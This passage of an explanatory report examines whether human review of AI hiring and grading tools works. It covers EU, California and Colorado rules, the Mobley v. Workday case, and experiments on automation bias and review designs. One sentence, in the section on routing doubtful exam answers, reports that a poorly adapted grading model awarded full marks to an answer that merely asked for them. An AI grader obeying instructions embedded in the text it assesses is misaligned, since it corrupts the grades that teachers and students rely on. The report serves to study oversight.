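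When the regulations apply, people can ask how the tool processed their information, what it produced and how the business used the result. Businesses must also offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, except when they use some hiring tools that assess only a candidate's ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. Small companies are often exempt from the regulations altogether.

California has separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, that apply existing discrimination law to automated tools. They cover even tools that only "facilitate" a human decision, so a reviewer's involvement doesn't exempt the employer. If someone sues, relevant evidence includes whether the tool was tested for bias, how good the testing was, and what it found. Employers must keep the related records for four years.

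### Colorado

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027, including decisions about jobs and educational opportunities. It covers a tool that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

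An employer must give notice before using such a tool. If the outcome is adverse, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the tool's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override, consider the available primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output, and must not "default to the system output".

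This definition comes closer than the others to prohibiting automation bias itself. But most people will get such a review only if they ask for it, and they can't sue under this law if they are denied one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the employer 60 days to fix the problem.

The law is also less relevant to ordinary grading than the AI Act. It would cover a scholarship decision, but a mark on a weekly essay may be too routine. Schools covered by the federal student-records law can use their existing procedures for notices and appeals. The law exempts tools that only summarise information for a reviewer, provided they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A summary that describes a candidate as lacking "depth" would be hard to fit within that exemption.

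Employers objected to the rules the attorney general drafted to implement the law. Under an October draft, the state would presume that a tool's output had influenced a decision if the reviewer had seen the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would also apply when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the tool.

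Crenshaw is right about what agreement can prove. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer has the records. Crenshaw also says that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the output. The law further requires that reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. As he describes them, the presumption arises once the employer has reviewed a score or recommendation before or during the decision. The employer can rebut it with evidence of what else the reviewer looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

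A lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could still delay the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of the suit, but Zweifel-Keegan and Staney, who wrote later, both give 1 January 2027 as the start date.

### A recruiter who confirms 98 of 100 rejections

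Suppose software recommends rejecting 100 applicants. A recruiter with the authority to override these recommendations does so twice and confirms the other 98 after about five seconds each. The whole review takes a little over eight minutes.

Under the GDPR, the employer would argue that a person made every decision and that the two overrides prove it. The 98% rate alone doesn't disprove this, because a careful reviewer would also confirm 98 rejections if only two were wrong. The five-second review time is more damaging to the employer's case, since recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment took about 20 seconds to judge a single skill from a short résumé without a tool. The regulators' guidelines require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and a recruiter can't do that for an ordinary application in five seconds.

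A court would therefore probably treat the 98 rejections as solely automated. The employer would then need one of the Article 22 exceptions, and 100 rejections are far fewer than the tens of thousands of applications in the guidelines' example. The applicants could also demand an explanation of how the software had used their data.

The answer might be different if each rejection depended on one fact that is quick to check. A hospital recruiter can see in five seconds that an applicant for a nursing post has no nursing licence. But the recruiter would have to check the application itself, because the tool's output may be wrong.

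In Colorado, the employer couldn't avoid the law just by showing that someone had confirmed the rejections. The recruiter saw the recommendations, so the state would presume that they influenced the decisions, and the recruiter's five seconds per file would do little to rebut that presumption. The employer would have to explain the tool's role to all 98 people and, on request, give them a meaningful review where commercially reasonable. The recruiter's original check wouldn't count as that review if it involved no primary evidence.

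If the recruiter had instead read every application and judged it independently, the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions would not apply. The employer would have a weaker argument in Colorado, where the law has no blanket exemption for decisions that people review. The law firm ZwillGen thinks an employer could argue that a tool has no material influence if a reviewer examines every output and the underlying information and judges independently. But a score may influence even a recruiter who reads the application carefully.

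The best evidence that the review was independent would be a judgment the recruiter recorded before seeing the recommendation. Logs can show whether the recruiter opened the CV and for how long, but an open file doesn't prove that anyone read it. Written reasons help if they refer to details in the application and don't merely repeat the tool's summary.

The two overrides are hard to interpret without an estimate of how many rejections were wrong. If ten were wrong, the recruiter missed at least eight. To make that estimate, the employer could have another recruiter reassess a sample of the rejected applications without seeing the scores. It could also test the first recruiter by planting some mistaken rejections among the real recommendations. If the recruiter confirmed all 20 of 20 planted mistakes, and these were typical of the tool's errors, then the recruiter almost certainly catches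 fewer than 14% of them.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the first draft of the state's rules from August, would have required some of these records for reviews that applicants request, including timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification. The draft would also have barred the tool from assisting with the second review.

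But the draft also treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, even though a recruiter who reversed two rejections at random would have produced the same sign. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer only confirms that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold. This check can catch a technical fault, but it can't show that the threshold was sensible. Green has a similar worry, that a review can make a tool look safe without examining whether anyone should use it.

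### When a plausible reason helps an employer

A plausible reason is most useful to an employer accused of intentional discrimination. Under Title VII, the main American law against employment discrimination, an applicant without direct evidence of intent usually begins by showing that the circumstances suggest discrimination. The employer then states a legitimate reason for its decision, and the applicant must prove that this reason is a pretext. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the employer only has to produce evidence that could support its stated reason. It doesn't have to persuade the court that this was the real reason.

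An algorithmic justification such as "limited management experience" can easily serve this purpose. Some courts also accept a mistaken reason if the manager honestly believed it. A manager who trusted an unfaithful explanation may therefore have a good defence even if race affected the score, because the manager did not intend to discriminate.

A reason for rejecting someone can hurt the employer's case if the employer excused the same weakness in other applicants. In Karvonen and Marks's example, the résumé's presentation counted heavily against Todd Baker but not against Tamika Williams. Such differences are common evidence that the stated reason is a pretext. However, rejected applicants rarely see how the tool described anyone else, so they would usually have to sue before they could compare.

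A plausible reason helps an employer much less in an adverse impact case, because the applicant doesn't need to prove intent. The applicant shows that a particular hiring practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A written explanation for each candidate doesn't show that the score predicts how well people do the job. Even if the employer meets that burden, the applicant can win by identifying an effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

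Human review isn't in itself a defence to a discrimination claim. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed adverse-impact claims against managers' subjective decisions. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), it held that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory test earlier in the process. Managers who correct the balance at interviews therefore don't remedy the harm to people the software has already rejected.

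Courts also look at particular jobs, as Dunham (2026) explains in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A reassuring average like the one for pymetrics can hide violations in individual positions.

The federal government has largely stopped using this doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and the Justice Department to stop relying on it. The EEOC had already deleted its guidance on adverse impact caused by hiring software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. But the order didn't change the statute, so applicants can still sue.

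The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that companies using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 positions. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests nobody read the application, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the judge found only that the complaint adequately alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which was enough for the case to continue. Dunham describes the ruling more broadly, as holding that Workday can be treated as an employer.

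In May 2025, the judge provisionally let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* attributes the decision to the allegation that the applicants all faced the same policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system to score or screen them. Workday can ask the judge to reconsider after both sides exchange evidence. Evidence that some employers' recruiters made independent decisions could help Workday argue that the applicants' cases are too different to try together.

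In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing writes that an order of 6 March 2026 changed little. When Dunham reported on the case in June, the judge was considering Workday's liability under California law. The court had not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

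## Which ways of arranging review have worked?

The AI Act and Colorado's law both call for trained reviewers with the authority to override, but leave employers and schools to decide how to organize the review. Researchers have tested several arrangements, mostly on students and paid online workers. Telling reviewers to be careful has done little to improve their decisions. Changing which cases reviewers see or what the tool shows them has produced more promising results.

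### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

An employer can warn reviewers that the tool makes mistakes, or remind them that the decision is theirs. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both on 93 people, 90% of them students. Each participant used a recruitment dashboard to pick the best five of ten applicants, once for a marketing post and once for a post managing a psychosocial centre. The researchers had planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it didn't recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

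One group read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. Another read that EU law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group got only basic instructions.

The warning increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, warned participants opened an average of about 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. But they didn't pick significantly better applicants. They averaged 4.39 correct picks out of five in each task, while the control group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. The warned participants still rated their own decisions more highly, perhaps partly because the rating scale asked whether they had checked the dashboard's assessments.

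However, an improvement would have been hard to detect in this experiment. With about 30 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 applicants, but the control group already averaged 4.46 out of 5, so the largest possible improvement was 0.54. A warning might help more in a harder task.

The reminder made people feel more responsible but didn't significantly affect their checking or their picks. Kupfer and colleagues suggest this is because people in experiments expect to be judged anyway. They also cite flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. In another simulation, two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, so adding a second reviewer may not help.

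Both measures are based on the safeguard view's assumption that an attentive reviewer will catch errors. The reminder is also useful to an employer that wants to avoid blame, because it states in writing that the recruiter is responsible, whether or not it improves any decision. Only ten participants had worked in personnel management, so the results provide little evidence about professionals.

### Bias exercises

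The implicit association test is common in workplace training on unconscious bias. In the version Wilson and colleagues used, people sort words and pictures related to race and social status as fast as they can, and differences in their speed indicate how closely they associate the two. The test takes about five minutes. Some participants took it before choosing job candidates, and others afterwards.

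Taking the test first seemed to make choices less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. In the version with Asian candidates, the preference for them in low-status jobs fell by 12.6%. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was. The evidence that taking the test first had some effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one of these shifts.

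Wilson and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the exercise made people less likely to follow the AI. The exercise may have weakened participants' own stereotypes without protecting them from a biased recommendation. Participants' test scores also did not help predict their choices, so an employer couldn't use the scores to select unbiased reviewers.

The exercise is meant to improve the reviewer, which makes sense if the reviewer is supposed to be a safeguard. It is cheap to run, but the participants were recruited online. They also made their choices in the same session as the exercise, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until a recruiter's next vacancy.

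### Making reviewers think first

An interface can also make it harder to accept advice immediately. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

*To Trust or to Think* tested three ways of presenting AI advice to 199 online workers. The task was to look at a photo of a meal and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and others had to click to see it.

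| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection helped people catch errors, though they still caught far fewer than people working without the AI. It did not make them more accurate overall. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain from catching errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the designs in this experiment reduced reliance on correct advice. Participants found the forced-reflection designs more complex, and the three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

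The paper concludes that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard. Among them, the share choosing the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But the two drops are too similar in size, given their margins of error, to show that the groups responded differently.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, a task more like judging applicants than swapping ingredients is. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes research suggesting that people in a hurry may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the advice first. Judging first may therefore be least practical for the recruiters with the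 most applications.

Having reviewers judge each file before they see the tool's score leaves a record of independent judgement, which a delay or an extra click does not. Employers usually lack such a record, and it helps to answer critics like Green. Those who see reviewers as a source of noise would also let a formula combine the first judgement with the tool's score. In the experiment on true and false statements by Agarwal and colleagues, mistakes in combining the two accounted for at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers. But judging every file first uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. None of these experiments tested teachers or recruiters at work.

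### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

If reviewers can't give every case proper attention, a school can have them read only the cases where the tool is unsure. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027), in *CHiLLER*, describe such a system for short exam answers, built at Stockholm University. A language model gives each possible mark a score *s* according to how likely it finds that mark. The system turns these scores into probabilities:

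probability of a mark = e^(*s*/*T*) / (sum of e^(*s*/*T*) over all possible marks).

The most probable mark becomes the grade, and its probability is the system's confidence. A larger *T* lowers this confidence. The researchers set *T* using answers that a teacher had already graded, so that marks given with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. Answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold go to the teacher.

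Raikote and colleagues tested this on 180 answers from a master's course in data mining. The model made 12 large errors, meaning its mark differed from the teacher's by two or more.

| Confidence threshold | Answers the teacher reads | Large errors among them | Large errors nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 8 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 29 (16%) | 9 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 11 | 1 |

At the recommended threshold of 0.50, the teacher reads 29 answers, which include 9 of the 12 large errors (75%). A random 29 answers would include about two, so the routing clearly helps. But the other three large errors would reach students unread, along with about 24 marks that were off by one. Because the test had only 12 large errors, the true share sent to the teacher could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

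The system also saves less work than it appears to. The exam had 976 answers, and the system needed 796 teacher-graded ones to adapt the model and set its confidence. Counting those, the teacher would have graded 825 answers, or 85% of the exam. Grading fewer answers at the start would save more time, but this test doesn't show how well the system would then work. Raikote and colleagues found that reusing a setting from earlier years made the model overconfident on the new exam.

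The test used existing marks, so no teacher graded a live exam with the system. An error therefore counted as caught once the answer reached a teacher. In practice, teachers see the model's mark on screen, and the Greek teachers corrected only about half of the error in a wrong mark. Hiding the mark would avoid this. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. They also found that showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining cases made no measurable difference.

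Routing fails when a tool is confident and wrong. In another test, a poorly adapted version of the Stockholm model gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was simply a request for full marks. Teachers could also read a random sample of the confident cases, which would at least show how often this happens.

This arrangement follows from the noise view, since it uses people only where they are likely to do better than the tool. The number of cases left for people depends on the tool. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. That estimate is for fact-checking, where the answer is known, and may not apply to hiring. Critics like Green would object if a school advertised human oversight of an exam when nobody had read most of the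 answers.

### Bonuses, planted errors and override targets

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite on extra effort, also tested a bonus. Online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in companies' emissions reports, and half of the workers could win an extra £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small and hard to win. Spotting some errors also required knowledge that the workers lacked and couldn't quickly gain in response to a bonus. They caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that depended on the reporting rules.

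Some participants had to enter the right figure after rejecting the AI's, while others only had to click "incorrect". The extra effort discouraged useful corrections, but participants who had to enter a figure also changed fewer correct figures to wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. An employer that asks for written reasons for each override can probably expect fewer overrides, both right and wrong. If the tool is usually right, that could improve average accuracy while leaving more wrongly rejected applicants without a correction. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether the AI's suggestion is right and another supply the correction, so that the person judging doesn't create more work for themselves by disagreeing.

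The participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. They were still more accurate overall, but the AI was wrong in four of the seven tables that counted, which favours sceptics. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, their unnecessary corrections could outweigh the useful ones, so this result is weak support for choosing sceptical reviewers.

Planted errors are another way to keep reviewers alert. Kupfer and colleagues propose inserting errors into a hiring tool on purpose and pointing them out when a reviewer misses them, but they did not test this. The reason to expect it to work is that a mistaken rejection rarely comes to light, whereas the employer always knows about a missed plant. Take the earlier example, with a checking cost of 1, a detection rate of 0.8, a loss of 20 for a missed plant and an expected loss of 2 for a missed real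 error. With a tool that is 98% accurate and a share *x* of planted files, checking pays when

0.8 × (20*x* + 2 × 0.02 × (1 − *x*)) > 1,

which means when *x* is above about 6%. The reviewer would then let through 0.4% of real cases with errors instead of 2%, at the price of reading the extra files.

Telling reviewers which suggestions were wrong probably affects how they handle later ones. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all wrong for some participants and all right for others, without telling them which, and this did not change how they handled the rest. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of process control in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. Planted errors are safest in invented applications or exam answers, because an error planted in a real file could harm someone if the correction failed.

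Planted errors appeal to people who see the reviewer as a safeguard, but they also help answer critics like Green, because they test whether staff can oversee the tool. However, they measure any one reviewer only roughly. Someone who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

Monitoring override rates takes less work, but setting a target for them can make decisions worse. Suppose a tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 applications and the employer expects staff to override 5% of its recommendations. A recruiter who meets the target by overriding 50 at random will correct two or three errors and reverse about 47 correct decisions, almost doubling the number of errors. Beck and colleagues suggest the more modest step of flagging people who always accept or always reject the tool's suggestions. They did not test this and doubt it would change the broader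 pattern.

Some employers can monitor results instead of overrides. At Jobindex, people contacted by recruiters can say whether the suggested job suited them, so the company learns something about how well its recruiters choose. But it gets no feedback from suitable people who were never contacted. Kaya and Bogers describe this feedback but don't test whether it makes recruiters more careful.

### Changing what reviewers see

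A tool's most accurate recommendation is not always the most useful one for a person who has information the tool lacks. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 online participants, who each decided which of 25 invented applicants to hire. Participants saw the role each applicant was applying for, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Participants knew that applicants for engineering jobs were always good. For sales and communications jobs, the role was a weak guide to whether an applicant was good, and personality type was a better one.

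| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| Best guess, but no advice on some personality types | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Both changes | 80.1% |

The best guess only brought people up to the 76% that the algorithm could achieve alone. They did better with the advice designed for the uncertain roles, although it differed from the best guess for just one of the five personality types. The best guess for that type was "hire", but only because the engineers among them brought the share of good applicants high enough. The redesigned algorithm advised against hiring anyone of that type and left participants to make an exception for the engineers, which they often did.

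An employer could easily reject this better design. It makes more mistakes than the standard one when people follow it blindly, so it would look worse in an audit of the tool alone. Participants also overrode it more often, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7%, which a manager who monitors overrides might see as a problem.

The design takes from the safeguard view the idea that people know things a tool doesn't, and from the noise view the idea that they should leave the rest to the tool. The designer has to know what the reviewers know, which is much harder in real hiring than in a game. Reviewers also have to understand the advice. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got a question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefits were clear only among the other 585.

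Replacing a single score with more detail has weaker support. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, some participants saw one matching percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The second group spent longer on the opening screen but did not pick significantly better applicants. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, when people had to make every decision, a three-level signal worked about as well as the AI's exact estimate. A red, amber or green label is therefore not necessarily worse than a precise score, provided someone reads the underlying files.

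Giving reviewers better evidence without a verdict has more support from real hiring. In *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of reports on AI-led interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. But an interview contains more information than a résumé, so the gain may have little to do with how the reports presented that information.

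The strongest evidence from professionals at work is still the gain Jabarian and Henkel found when recruiters assessed AI-led interviews without a recommendation. But no group of recruiters assessed the same interviews with a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether leaving it out helped.
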